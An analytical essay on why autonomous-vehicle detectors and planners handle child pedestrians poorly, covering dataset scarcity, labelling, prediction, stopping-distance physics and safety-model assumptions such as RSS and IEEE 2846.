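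Some developers train their detectors only on adult-sized pedestrians. The simulated pedestrians in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* are all between 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall, which excludes almost all young children and many women. The detector was also mistaking bollards, bins and shrubs for people, so the researchers added eight kinds of street clutter to the training data as background. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but a detector trained on only tall pedestrians and many low background objects might learn to classify toddlers as background too.

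The results of Ma and colleagues suggest that better training could help. When they replaced the camera detector with a stronger one and kept the same lidar detector, the score for children rose from 16.7 to 32.1. The children were the same size in both tests, so size can't have been the only obstacle. Training the camera detector on more images raised the average score for rare classes by 6.6 points, although that average includes objects such as strollers and debris as well as children.

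Scarcity only partly explains why children are harder to detect. Strollers have about half as many labeled boxes in nuScenes as children do, yet the best system scored 45.4 for strollers and 32.1 for children. An earlier system from the same line of research, described in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022), scored 38.8 for strollers and 16.9 for children under a more lenient scoring method. A likely reason is that children closely resemble adults, a much more common class. When a detector can't distinguish a child from an adult, the label "adult" will usually be correct because there are about a hundred times as many adults.

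Adding generated images of children to training data has had mixed results in a related task, recognising the age of people in surveillance images. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained software to describe people, including whether they were under 16. On two datasets, adding generated images raised the score for recognising under-16s by about 3 points at best. On a third, which tests the software on people it has not seen in training, the score fell no matter how many images were added. The software classified people who had already been found, so this is only indirect evidence about pedestrian detectors, but it suggests that generated images of children may be a poor substitute for real ones.

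### Is size the whole explanation?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well detectors find real children and adults who are the same height in pixels. The closest evidence that size is the main cause is the simulation by Pathiraja and colleagues, which used three virtual children.

Size may not be the only reason detectors miss more children. In the example above, the 50-pixel rule left median heights of 88 pixels for adults and 80 for children. Li and colleagues applied a similar rule in their audit, yet Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children. An eight-pixel difference seems too small to make a detector miss children five times as often. But this assumes that children and adults were at similar distances from the camera. If most of the labelled children were on distant pavements and only just above the 50-pixel limit, size could explain much more of the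 gap.

Researchers could test this without collecting any new images, because Li and colleagues have released their data, labels and code. For each of the 591 children, they could select several adults from the same dataset with nearly the same pixel height, in similar light and equally visible, and compare the miss rates. Alternatively, they could use everyone in the data and fit a model such as

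log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* log *h* + *c* × child

where *p* is the probability of a miss, *h* is the person's height in pixels, and "child" is 1 for a child and 0 for an adult. If size explains the whole gap, *c* should be close to zero once the model also includes lighting and dataset. With 591 children, a remaining gap of more than about 5 percentage points should be large enough to distinguish from chance.

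Khoshkdahan and colleagues did a similar check for posture by repeating their analysis with only people more than 110 pixels tall. The average differences between postures changed by less than 1.5 points, so pixel height explained very little of the effect of posture. The same check would be quick to run for age, but it might leave too few children in the sample for a precise answer.

If detectors still missed children more often than adults at equal pixel height, a simulator could help find the cause. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) uses 7,394 images from the CARLA driving simulator, along with each pedestrian's distance, visible fraction, pixel count and body model. Researchers could place a child in a simulated scene, then replace the child with an adult figure shrunk to the same height and leave everything else unchanged. They could also retrain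 the detector on more images of children. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | If only size matters | If learned body proportions also matter |
|---|---|---|
| Child and adult at the same distance | Detector misses the child more often | Detector misses the child more often |
| Child and adult equally tall in pixels | Equal miss rates | Detector misses the child more often |
| Child and shrunken adult in the same place | Equal miss rates | Detector misses the child more often |
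| Retraining with more children, sizes unchanged | Gap stays about the same | Gap narrows |

The existing audits mostly resemble the test in the top row, where both explanations predict the same result. The retraining test would need a control in which researchers add the same number of small, distant adults. Otherwise, any improvement might come from training on small figures of any age.

If size is the main cause, a camera needs a focal length of 1,750 pixels instead of 1,000 to make a 1-metre child appear 50 pixels tall at 35 metres. A longer lens would do this but narrow the camera's view, which could cut out a child approaching from the side. A sensor with more pixels would keep the wide view, but each image would have about three times as many pixels to process.

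## How many children are in the driving datasets, and how are they labelled?

To train or test a detector on children, developers need images with labelled children. Public driving datasets contain few such images. The table shows how many boxes human labellers drew around children and adults. The figures for nuScenes come from the data card *NuScenes Dataset*, and the others come from labels that Li and colleagues added for their audit.

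| Images | Boxes around children | Boxes around adults | Children's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (Boston and Singapore) | 2,066 | 208,240 | 1.0% |
| CityPersons (mostly German cities) | 233 | 4,568 | 4.9% |
| EuroCity, day | 100 | 4,498 | 2.2% |
| EuroCity, night | 68 | 4,165 | 1.6% |
| BDD100K (American cities) | 190 | 6,293 | 2.9% |

The nuScenes figure of 2,066 boxes suggests more children than the dataset contains. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, in which labellers drew boxes for two moments in each second. A child who stays in view for a whole scene gets about 40 boxes, so the 2,066 boxes could show as few as 52 children. If each child was in view for five seconds, there would be about 200. A detector learns less from 40 views of one child in the same coat than from 40 different children.

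### Fewer children than in the population

People under 15 make up 14.6% of the EU's population, three times the share of children in CityPersons and almost seven times the share in EuroCity's daytime images. If ages are spread evenly among under-18s, about 15% of Americans are under 13, five times the share of children in BDD100K.

These shares need not match, because children may spend less time on the street than adults. If children are a share *p* of the population and spend *r* times as long as adults on the street while the cars are recording, their expected share of the pedestrians is

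*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 14.6%, the CityPersons figure requires an *r* of about 0.3, and the EuroCity daytime figure requires about 0.13. Both values are possible. Children are in school for part of the day, parents drive the younger ones or push them in strollers, and few children are out after dark, which fits the lower share in EuroCity's night images. Both figures come from European cities in daylight, and the same annotators judged the ages, so the difference probably comes from the streets and hours the recording teams chose. In datasets this small, a single school outing could also add 20 or 30 children.

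For the nuScenes dataset, Caesar and colleagues drove in five districts of Boston and Singapore, selected 15 hours of recordings and picked out 1,000 "interesting" scenes by hand. They looked for busy intersections, jaywalkers, and rare objects such as ambulances and animals. They don't mention looking for children or driving past schools.

A dataset doesn't need the same share of children as the street, because the number of children matters more for testing. If a detector misses about 44% of children, a test needs roughly 2,400 of them to reduce the sampling error to 2 percentage points either way, four times as many as Li and colleagues had. At the share they found, collecting that many children by chance would mean labelling about 80,000 pedestrians. Recording outside schools and playgrounds would be much quicker, although a detector tested only there might do worse elsewhere.

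### Who counts as a child?

Most driving datasets don't include people's ages, so researchers have to add age labels afterwards. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues added them for about 90,000 people in six datasets in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Unlike Li and colleagues, they let annotators answer "unknown".

| Dataset | Child | Age unknown | Both together |
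|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2.71% | 4.13% | 6.84% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler (mostly cyclists) | 0.32% | 1.40% | 1.72% |
| CityPersons | 2.34% | 5.85% | 8.19% |
| EuroCity | 1.32% | 3.20% | 4.52% |
| BDD100K | 0.94% | 3.64% | 4.58% |
| nuImages | 0.95% | 2.72% | 3.67% |

In every dataset, people of unknown age outnumber children. Even if all of these people were children, children would still make up a much smaller share of each dataset than of the population.

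Li and colleagues found more children than Fernández Llorca and colleagues did in the three datasets that both teams labelled, with about twice the share in CityPersons and three times the share in BDD100K. The teams mostly labelled different images, and their rules also differed. Fernández Llorca and colleagues told annotators to choose "kid" only for people who were clearly distinguishable as children, up to about 12 years old, and called small size "a must", so a tall eleven-year-old would count as an adult or as unknown.

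They also left out anyone whose box covered fewer than 6,000 pixels. A box of that area is about 110 pixels tall if it is twice as tall as it is wide. Like the 50-pixel rule, this removes more children than adults, which partly explains the shortage of children in the table. With the same example camera, the limit is about 16 metres for the adult and 9 metres for the 1-metre child. If 10% of the people on a street were children of that height, spread evenly along it, they would make up about 6% of the people who passed the filter.

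Five annotators labelled a shared sample so that the researchers could check how well they agreed. They agreed on age 94.7% of the time, which sounds excellent, but nearly everyone in the sample was an adult, so annotators who guessed in the same proportions would have agreed 90.9% of the time. A standard measure called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is about 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Li and colleagues report values between 0.83 and 0.93 for two annotators who had to choose between "child" and "adult".

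Much of the disagreement among the five annotators came from the "unknown" option. None of them chose it for 5,352 people in the sample, and they were unanimous about all but 50 of those. But at the overall rate of about 1%, one would expect only 50 or 60 children in this group. That is close to the number of people they disagreed about, so a few changed votes could noticeably alter the count of children.

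### Labels that hide children

The nuScenes dataset labels children separately, as one of 23 classes. Its detection contest merges similar classes and removes those with fewer than 10,000 boxes, according to the supplement to *nuScenes*, so it scores children only as part of the "pedestrian" class. The contest excludes strollers and wheelchairs, so missing them does not lower a detector's score.

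A detector can also miss every child with almost no effect on its score. Children make up 0.94% of the merged class, so a detector that found all the other pedestrians and no children would still find 99% of pedestrians. Under the 10,000-box rule, the rarer a group is in the recordings, the less reason contestants have to detect it. The rule is still reasonable for a contest, because a score based on a few examples is mostly noise.

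Researchers can undo the merger, as Ma and colleagues did, because the original labels are still in the data. But the labels are easy to overlook. The *NuScenes Dataset* card describes age as "not annotated", even though its own table includes a count of children.

The Waymo Open Dataset has no labels for children. Its boxes mark four classes of object: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A subset of the images has more detailed labels in 28 classes, which separate motorcyclists from cyclists and birds from other animals, but not children from adults. A researcher could instead treat anyone whose three-dimensional box is under 1.3 metres tall as a probable child, but this would wrongly include adults who are sitting or crouching. Waymo also marks body points from nose to ankle for some pedestrians, which could help to exclude these adults. Nobody seems to have published such an analysis.

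Whether labellers record age may depend on what the customer orders. Scale AI's *Private Docs Introduction*, a guide from the company that labelled nuScenes, describes a standard pedestrian label that covers adults, children and babies, but customers can ask for separate adult and child labels. If they don't, somebody has to look at every pedestrian again to find out how often a detector misses children.

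Even a dataset that labels children and adults separately can give misleading miss rates, depending on what labellers do when they are unsure. Suppose a test contains 1,000 adults, of whom the detector misses 20%, and 100 children. It misses 30% of the 70 children who are easy to recognise and 60% of the other 30, who are blurred or half turned away. The true miss rate for children is 39%. If labellers choose "adult" whenever they are unsure, the measured rate will be 30% for children and about 21% for adults, and the gap will shrink from 19 points to 9. If they can choose "unknown" instead, the adults' rate will be correct, but the children's will still be too low because it excludes the doubtful cases.

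The error can also make the detector look worse on children than it is. A rule that counts only small people as children leaves out the tallest children, who are probably the easiest to detect.

Doubtful labels create a similar problem in training. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) found that a pedestrian detector improved when highly ambiguous examples were left out of its training data. It also warned that researchers need to understand the data well to keep it representative. The study's summary doesn't mention children, but if labels for small, partly hidden figures are more often ambiguous, leaving out ambiguous examples could remove a disproportionate number of children.

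### Does privacy explain the shortage?

The nuScenes team blurred faces and number plates. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team set its face-detection software to blur too much rather than too little, and that it provides a form for people who want an image taken down. For nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 photographs, the team reviewed the 1,000 images in which pedestrians appeared largest and removed about 50 in which people were too close to the camera.

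These measures take little away from the data. Fifty images are about 0.05% of nuImages, and blurring a child's face removes one clue to age but leaves the body visible. In a box 110 pixels tall, an adult's head is only about 14 pixels high, so the face would show little detail even without blurring.

The law is a more serious constraint, at least in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not forbid filming children in the street, but a company that records passers-by without asking them will usually have to rely on Article 6(1)(f). This permits the use of personal data for a legitimate interest unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh it, "in particular where the data subject is a child". Training cars not to hit children is a strong interest, and children benefit from it. But a team that parks a camera car outside a school to film more children would have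 to justify this more carefully than one that films whoever happens to walk past.

Some datasets avoid the problem by including only adults. Meta paid adults to appear in Casual Conversations, a collection of videos for checking whether software works equally well for different groups. It could ask each of them for consent, whereas filming a child would require a parent's consent. The driving datasets in the tables record passers-by, and all include some children. Privacy rules may discourage companies from collecting or sharing more, but they don't explain why cars that film everyone on the street record so few children.

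Recording teams cannot ethically stage the most useful scenes, such as a child running out in front of a moving car. Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña (2026) give this as one reason for simulating pedestrians in *ARCANE-PedSynth*.

### Does adding artificial children help?

The simplest artificial method is to cut children out of existing images and paste them into others. In *Enhancing YOLOv11n for Reliable Child Detection in Noisy Surveillance Footage*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried this with images from a daycare centre. They pasted 2,903 children into the training images, which already contained 15,518 real ones. They placed some in the middle of the picture, some partly outside it and some overlapping other children, and matched each cut-out to the brightness and noise of its surroundings.

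The detector trained on the original images found 92.5% of the 3,755 children in the test images. When images with pasted children were added to the training set, it found 93.7%, or about 45 more children. But a version trained with added noise and lighting changes instead of pasted children found 93.5%. Both versions had about 50% more training images than the original, so much of the small gain may come from training on more images of any kind. The paper's summary also overstates the improvement in average precision, giving it as 0.7% where the results table shows 0.4 points.

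The test used real children, but it was done indoors with a single camera, and the training images already contained thousands of children. So it can't show whether pasting would help with a driving dataset in which one pedestrian in a hundred is a child.

Riaz and colleagues generate whole scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. By default, only 9% of CARLA's pedestrians cross the road. The researchers' software can raise this to between 40% and 75%, and it labels each pedestrian in every image as crossing or not crossing. They used it to make 533 clips with 3,426 pedestrians in twelve kinds of weather and light.

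Each simulated pedestrian has one of five characters, which determine walking speed, hesitation and willingness to cross. The "parent with child" character accounts for 15% of the pedestrians. It walks slowly, at 0.8 to 1.2 metres per second, and pays more attention to traffic than most. The software can produce sudden crossings, but none of the five characters is based on how an unaccompanied child behaves. Riaz and colleagues trained a crossing-prediction program on two simulated towns and tested it on another. They say the good result does not prove the program would work on real streets, and the test included no real children.

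### Getting more from the children already recorded

Developers can also show a detector the same rare examples more often, a technique called resampling. Ma and colleagues discuss an earlier method, CBGS, that repeats lidar recordings containing rare objects and pastes copies of those objects into other scenes. It improved detection of moderately rare classes such as bicycles, but not significantly for the rarest, such as strollers and debris. They don't give a separate result for children, who are also among the rarest classes. Repeating examples of children gives them more weight in training, but if there are only 50 or 200 examples, the detector may memorise them.

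A more promising approach is to change how the detector uses the labels. Ma and colleagues train theirs to give each object several labels, so that a child is a "child", a "pedestrian" and an "object". The detector can then use what it learns from 200,000 boxes around adults to find children too, and it needs the 2,066 boxes around children mainly to learn how they differ from adults. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, the earlier paper that introduced this idea, reports an average gain of 5 points across all classes, not just children, from the labels and its other changes combined. Both papers include tests on real recordings of traffic with children in them, unlike the daycare study and the simulation.

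Self-training avoids most manual labelling by having a detector label new recordings, which developers then use to train the next detector. Waymo used a related method for its public motion dataset, which covers 574 hours of driving. A model trained on the smaller, human-labelled dataset drew the boxes. Labels made this way can repeat the detector's mistakes. If a detector with the average miss rates in Li and colleagues' audit labelled a street where 2.9% of pedestrians were children, only about 2.2% of the pedestrians it labelled would be children. The next detector would also learn to treat the missed children as background. Labelling software that works on finished recordings can reduce this problem, because it can find a child in a later, clearer image and trace the child's path back through earlier ones.

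People could label the rarest examples and leave the rest to software. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) tested this on pedestrians. The researchers started with human labels for 10% of the recordings and added another 10% of pedestrian tracks, chosen either at random or because a statistical model rated them as unusual. Choosing the unusual ones worked significantly better. But the researchers measured success on the 5% of pedestrians that the model rated rarest, and they don't say how many of these were children rather than, for example, adults carrying ladders. For vehicles, they used size as a measure of rarity. A similar test on the shortest pedestrians would have come much closer to showing whether the method works for children.

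Selecting rare material does little to raise the share of children in a dataset unless somebody looks for children specifically. According to Fong and colleagues, the makers of nuImages chose about three-quarters of its images because they were difficult for a detector, with a focus on night, bad weather and "rare classes like bicycles". Yet children made up only 0.95% of the people Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled in nuImages, almost the same share as in nuScenes.

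### What the companies have

The public datasets are a poor guide to what companies use. Waymo describes its open dataset as "only a fraction of the data" on which it trains its driving system. It left labels for children out of the public data, but it has presumably had its own for more than a decade, since Google was already training its prototypes to recognise children in 2015.

No company seems to have published how many children its training or test data contains. Waymo could publish the number of different children in its test data, broken down by height, lighting and how much of the body is visible, without releasing images or identifying anyone. These figures would show whether its tests could reveal a gap between how well its cars detect children and how well they detect adults.

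## Can a machine anticipate what a child will do?

A detector locates a child at the present moment. For the car to pass safely, its planning software also needs an estimate of where the child could be a second or two later. Most adults keep walking in the same direction, so a simple estimate usually works for them. Children are more likely to run, hesitate or turn back.

### How children behave near traffic

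A pedestrian waiting for a gap in traffic has to judge how soon the next car will arrive, which depends on its speed and distance. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* reviews research suggesting that children aged 5 to 12 rely more on distance. A car 50 metres away arrives in six seconds at 30 km/h and in three seconds at 60 km/h, but a child who goes by distance alone will treat the two gaps as equal.

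The same review describes an experiment by O'Neal and colleagues, who compared adults with children aged 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Each person had to choose a gap in a single lane of continuous traffic and time their entry into the road. Both skills improved steadily with age and reached adult level by 14. The 12-year-olds made up for their poorer timing by choosing larger gaps than any other group, including adults. Other studies found that children wait longer than adults before setting off into a gap of similar size, which leaves them less time to cross. This delay could also cause errors in prediction software, because a child who is slow to set off looks much like one who has decided to wait.

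*Developing attentional control in naturalistic dynamic road crossing situations* puts the critical age for road-crossing skills at 11. Younger children spread their gaze more widely, looked more at things irrelevant to crossing, and made riskier decisions when gaps in traffic were short. The task had traffic from only one direction, so children may reach adult level at a later age on two-way streets.

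These experiments test children who are trying to cross carefully, but many of the children hit by cars run straight into the road. Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, analysed American police-reported crashes from 2016 to 2020, excluding those in driveways and car parks.

| Age | Pedestrian injuries from dart-outs | Pedestrian injuries away from intersections |
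|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 43% | 62% |
| 10–19 | 19% | 45% |
| 20–29 | 8% | 48% |
| 30–39 | 7% | 51% |

Dart-outs are the most common kind of pedestrian injury among children under ten. But cars hit far more 10- to 19-year-olds, so that group has more dart-out injuries, roughly 10,200 against 8,300. About 70% of the dart-out injuries among people under 40 were to people aged ten or older, so a car designed to anticipate dart-outs only from children under ten would be unprepared for most of them. Children also had fewer pedestrian injuries per head of population than adults in their twenties and thirties. Crash records leave out the children who stayed at the kerb, so developers can't use them to work out how likely a particular child is to run into the road.

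Children also move unpredictably in places without traffic. *Intrinsic group behaviour* (2017) studied people walking in pairs and found that pairs with a child were less likely to walk side by side and varied widely in speed. Short people are harder to track, so the researchers checked the videos to see whether sensor errors explained this, and concluded that the children really did move erratically. A running child also needs almost two metres to stop, so a child who first notices a car on reaching the edge of a parked van may still end up in front of the car.

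### What prediction software does with a track

The simplest prediction method is to assume that people will keep their current speed and direction. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp assessed this constant-velocity model alongside more elaborate methods on a widely used set of recordings of people walking (*Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, 2023). It was a good approximation in most cases, although it left out some common pedestrian behaviour. Neural networks can learn further patterns from recorded tracks, such as people slowing down at a kerb or stepping around each other.

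Researchers usually score these programs by average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions throughout the forecast, and final displacement error, the distance between them at the end. Averaging errors over many forecasts can hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose a child is walking along the pavement at 1 metre per second, then turns and runs into the road at 3 metres per second. One second later, the constant-velocity prediction is wrong by 3.2 metres. If this happens in one forecast out of a thousand, and the other 999 are wrong by 10 cm, the average error is only 10.3 cm.

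*Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) examines how often a forecast is wrong by more than a metre. It warns that the one-metre threshold is a practical choice, and that fewer large errors would not necessarily mean fewer crashes. No study of trajectory or crossing prediction seems to report errors for children separately, so nobody can say whether these programs do worse on children, or by how much.

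All of these methods start from a track, and the car has hardly any track of a child who has just appeared from behind a van. Suppose the car measures the child's position ten times a second, and each measurement is typically wrong by 10 cm. An estimate of the child's speed from the first two measurements is then typically wrong by 1.4 metres per second, a common walking speed. With five measurements the error falls to about 0.3 metres per second, and with ten to about 0.1. But ten measurements take 0.9 seconds, during which a car at 25 mph (40 km/h) travels ten metres.

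A longer track helps less if the child is standing still, because it contains no sign of which way the child will go. Many programs therefore predict several possible paths and give each a probability. Safety then depends on how the planning software uses the unlikely ones. If a program correctly gives a 98% probability that a child will stay at the kerb, about one such child in fifty will step out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an analysis of the accident in which a Cruise car dragged a woman, warns that high confidence about a pedestrian's intentions is a risky basis for accelerating. A car that speeds up towards someone in its path has less time to respond if the prediction is wrong.

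### The limit that physics sets

Even a perfect prediction can come too late for the car to stop. A car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during its reaction time *t*. It then brakes with constant deceleration *a*, so after braking for τ seconds its speed is *u* = *v* − *a*τ and it has travelled a further *x* = *v*τ − *a*τ²/2. Eliminating τ gives

*u*² = *v*² − 2*ax*

The car has stopped when *u* = 0, so the braking distance is *v*²/2*a*. Adding *vt* gives the stopping distance used earlier, *d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. If a child appears at a distance *s*, the car has only *s* − *vt* left in which to brake, and it hits the child at

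*u* = √(*v*² − 2*a*(*s* − *vt*))

If *s* is less than *vt*, the car hits the child at full speed before the brakes act. If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

In the earlier example, a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a level, dry road. The table adds a slower approach and an attentive human driver, who takes one second to react. The child stays in the car's path throughout.

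| Approach speed | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | stops after 7.9 metres | hits the child at 11 mph |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | hits the child at 18 mph | hits the child at 25 mph |

The human driver at 17 mph hits the child less hard than the machine does at 25 mph, despite taking twice as long to react. The machine may also need more than half a second. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) assume a full second for an automated car in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*. They note that some systems can classify and track a new road user within 0.4 seconds, but the brakes then need time to respond.

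Solving the stopping-distance equation for speed gives the fastest approach from which the car can still stop:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*as*) − *at*

| Child appears at | No reaction time at all | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 12 mph | 6 mph | 4 mph |
| 5 metres | 19 mph | 12 mph | 9 mph |
| 10 metres | 26 mph | 20 mph | 15 mph |
| 20 metres | 37 mph | 30 mph | 25 mph |

Faster detection helps a good deal. If the child appears 10 metres ahead, cutting the reaction time from one second to half a second raises the safe speed from 15 to 20 mph. But the column for no reaction time shows the highest safe speeds that better software could achieve. If a child appears 5 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, the car will hit the child however good its detector is. When a van blocks the view, the car can prevent this only by slowing down or steering further from the van before anyone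 appears.

### Driving as if someone were there

Graubohm and colleagues turned this reasoning into a rule for passing parked vehicles. Their software treats any hidden space large enough for a person as if it held someone, possibly a child, about to cross. If that person could reach the car's path before the front of the car passes, the software limits the car's speed with the formula above, using the distance to the point where the two would meet.

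The researchers assumed that a pedestrian walks at 1.6 metres per second, and that the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared. In a simulation of a 50 km/h street, the car passed one metre from a parked recreational vehicle. It had to start slowing about 20 metres before the vehicle, and for a short distance the rule kept it below 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace. A pedestrian walking at the assumed speed would cross the one-metre gap in about 0.6 seconds, before the car began to brake.

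They then simulated a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, where oncoming traffic forced the car to pass only 32.5 cm from three such vehicles.

| | No allowance for hidden people | Assumptions above | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed the rule allowed | no extra limit | 1.7 km/h | 0.02 km/h |
| Average speed past the vehicles | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 1.9 km/h |
| Time for the whole stretch | 16.8 seconds | 29.1 seconds | 76.0 seconds |

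The extreme assumptions combine a very slow reaction, black ice and pedestrians who sprint out. But the milder ones don't cover every child. Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run at about 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second. The rule made the car brake almost to a standstill at each vehicle, which they call extremely uncomfortable, and the car could still have hit a running child.

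Better sensor placement would reduce the delay. A sensor at the car's front corner has a view round a van earlier than one behind the windscreen, and a sensor on the roof can detect people over the bonnet of an ordinary parked car. It also helps if the car drives further from the parked vehicles, because its sensors then cover more of the gap and a hidden person has further to walk before reaching the car's path.

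*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) tested a less rigid planner, which weighs the risk from hidden areas when choosing both speed and path. In the simulation, a pedestrian walked out from between two parked cars. With this planner, the car detected the pedestrian from 6.5 metres away. With a planner that did not account for hidden people, the car detected the pedestrian from 5 metres away, while still at its original speed, and swerved past, apparently with 0.3 metres to spare. However, the pedestrian walked at only 0.84 metres per second. A child running at 10 km/h would move more than three times as fast, so the test provides little evidence about how the planner would handle a child who darts out.

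A cautious planner can also get stuck. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), a car had to pass a vehicle that blocked its view of a crosswalk. A planner that did not allow for a hidden pedestrian slowed to get round the vehicle, sped up again and narrowly missed a pedestrian. In another run, a cautious planner slowed the car to about 2 metres per second. At that speed, it planned over too short a distance to find a way round the vehicle.

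### What may a car assume about a pedestrian?

A car that allowed for everything a person could physically do would hardly move, so developers have to decide which possible actions the car will disregard. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, is an attempt to make these choices explicit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) translates the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas that specify the distance a car must keep and how it must respond when that distance becomes too short.

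On a residential street, RSS gives pedestrians priority and allows for a stationary pedestrian to set off in any direction. It assumes that the pedestrian accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second, covering 25 cm, and then brakes at the same rate, covering another 25 cm. The car must therefore be able to stay at least 50 cm away. Running children can brake about that hard, but it is doubtful that a child would notice the danger after half a second. A child chasing a ball who keeps accelerating at that rate will have covered a metre after one second.

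On some roads with a pavement, RSS lets the car assume that nobody will suddenly run from the pavement into the road. This assumption is sensible for most adults, but it rules out dart-outs by children.

The original paper gives a "kid" behind a parked car as an example of a hidden road user, but allows the car to assume that "the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in", meaning suddenly enter its path. Mobileye's later *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* starts from the opposite principle, that a car should drive slowly enough to avoid a child who emerges. It then calculates that allowing for a child running out at 10 km/h would limit the car to less than 1 metre per second, even 5 metres from the parked cars, and rejects this as "too defensive".

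Part of the calculation looks wrong. Both documents put the safe distance for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h at about 15 metres, but the half-second delay and the 2 metres per second squared they state give only about 5 metres. Five metres is still far enough to put a child in the path of a car passing two or three metres away, so Mobileye's difficulty remains.

Mobileye defines when the car is responsible for such a collision. The car is not responsible if it did not accelerate after the pedestrian came into view, braked once it had time to respond, and moved more slowly on average than the pedestrian between the pedestrian's appearance and the impact. The last condition is strict. A car that slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting a child, as Waymo says its car did in Santa Monica, would have averaged about 14 mph under the reaction and braking times assumed above. That is faster than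 a child running at 6 mph (10 km/h), so the car would be responsible.

Graubohm and colleagues point out that a car would have to pass hidden areas at less than 10 km/h to be sure of meeting this condition, although Mobileye had rejected very low speeds as too defensive. They also object that RSS mainly settles who is to blame, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, RSS could clear a car of blame for hitting a child if the child was running faster than the car.

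IEEE 2846, a technical standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, takes a more general approach. It lists what a developer must make assumptions about in common driving situations, such as a pedestrian's maximum speed and how quickly they can change direction. An overview by the standard's working group, IEEE (2022), defines behaviour as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

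A child's dart-out is plainly foreseeable by that definition, since Swedler and colleagues' figures imply more than 1,600 injuries a year from dart-outs among American children under ten. Yet the overview introduces the idea with the question of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian to "jump laterally into the road" or would consider what is reasonably foreseeable, as if these were alternatives. It puts pedestrians of all ages in a single class. Its scenarios with hidden road users take place at intersections, but most pedestrian injuries to children under ten happen elsewhere. The list of scenarios is not meant to be complete, and IEEE's *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems Amendment* adds more scenarios and road users.

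A car's response to people on foot depends heavily on the maximum speed its developer assumes they can reach. The overview lists maximum speeds from earlier research, ranging from 1.8 metres per second for people walking in one laboratory study to 12.4 for a runner, roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. Assuming the lower speed would exclude any child who runs, while assuming the higher one would make the car drive very slowly. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) offers methods for choosing and validating such values.

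The values can also be taken from recordings of real traffic, but they then depend on who was recorded. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, recorded on weekdays, when children were probably scarce. In 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing without a crosswalk, the highest speed was 8.24 metres per second, well above a child's running speed. The highest acceleration was 6.45 metres per second squared, which is probably a tracking error because it is more than twice the figure that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote for Bolt.

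Their limit on turning is more worrying. They give the fastest change of direction as 4.4 degrees per second, but at that rate a pedestrian would need 41 seconds to turn round. The unit may be a mistake, because 4.4 radians (about 250 degrees) per second would be plausible. If a developer used the figure as printed, the car would treat a child turning back in the middle of the road as unforeseeable.

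### Passing a child in plain view

A car has more information for predicting what a child will do when the child is visible, provided that its software treats the child differently from an adult. German law already makes this distinction. Under its principle of trust, drivers may rely on other people to obey traffic rules, but Graubohm and colleagues explain that this covers only adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement. A driverless car that follows the same principle must either recognise children or be as cautious around everyone as it would be around a child.

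The room a car leaves can be as valuable as a lower speed. Suppose a child stands at a distance *L* from the edge of the car's path and could run at speed *c*. The hardest case is a child who sets off just in time to meet the front of the car. The child needs *L*/*c* seconds to get there, so the car is *vL*/*c* metres away when the child starts to move. The car can stop within that distance if

*v* ≤ 2*a*(*L*/*c* − *t*)

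With a child who runs at 10 km/h, and the machine's reaction time and braking from the earlier example, this gives the following limits.

| Room between the child and the car's path | Highest speed at which the car can still stop |
|---|---|
| 2 metres | 7 mph |
| 3 metres | 18 mph |
| 4 metres | 29 mph |

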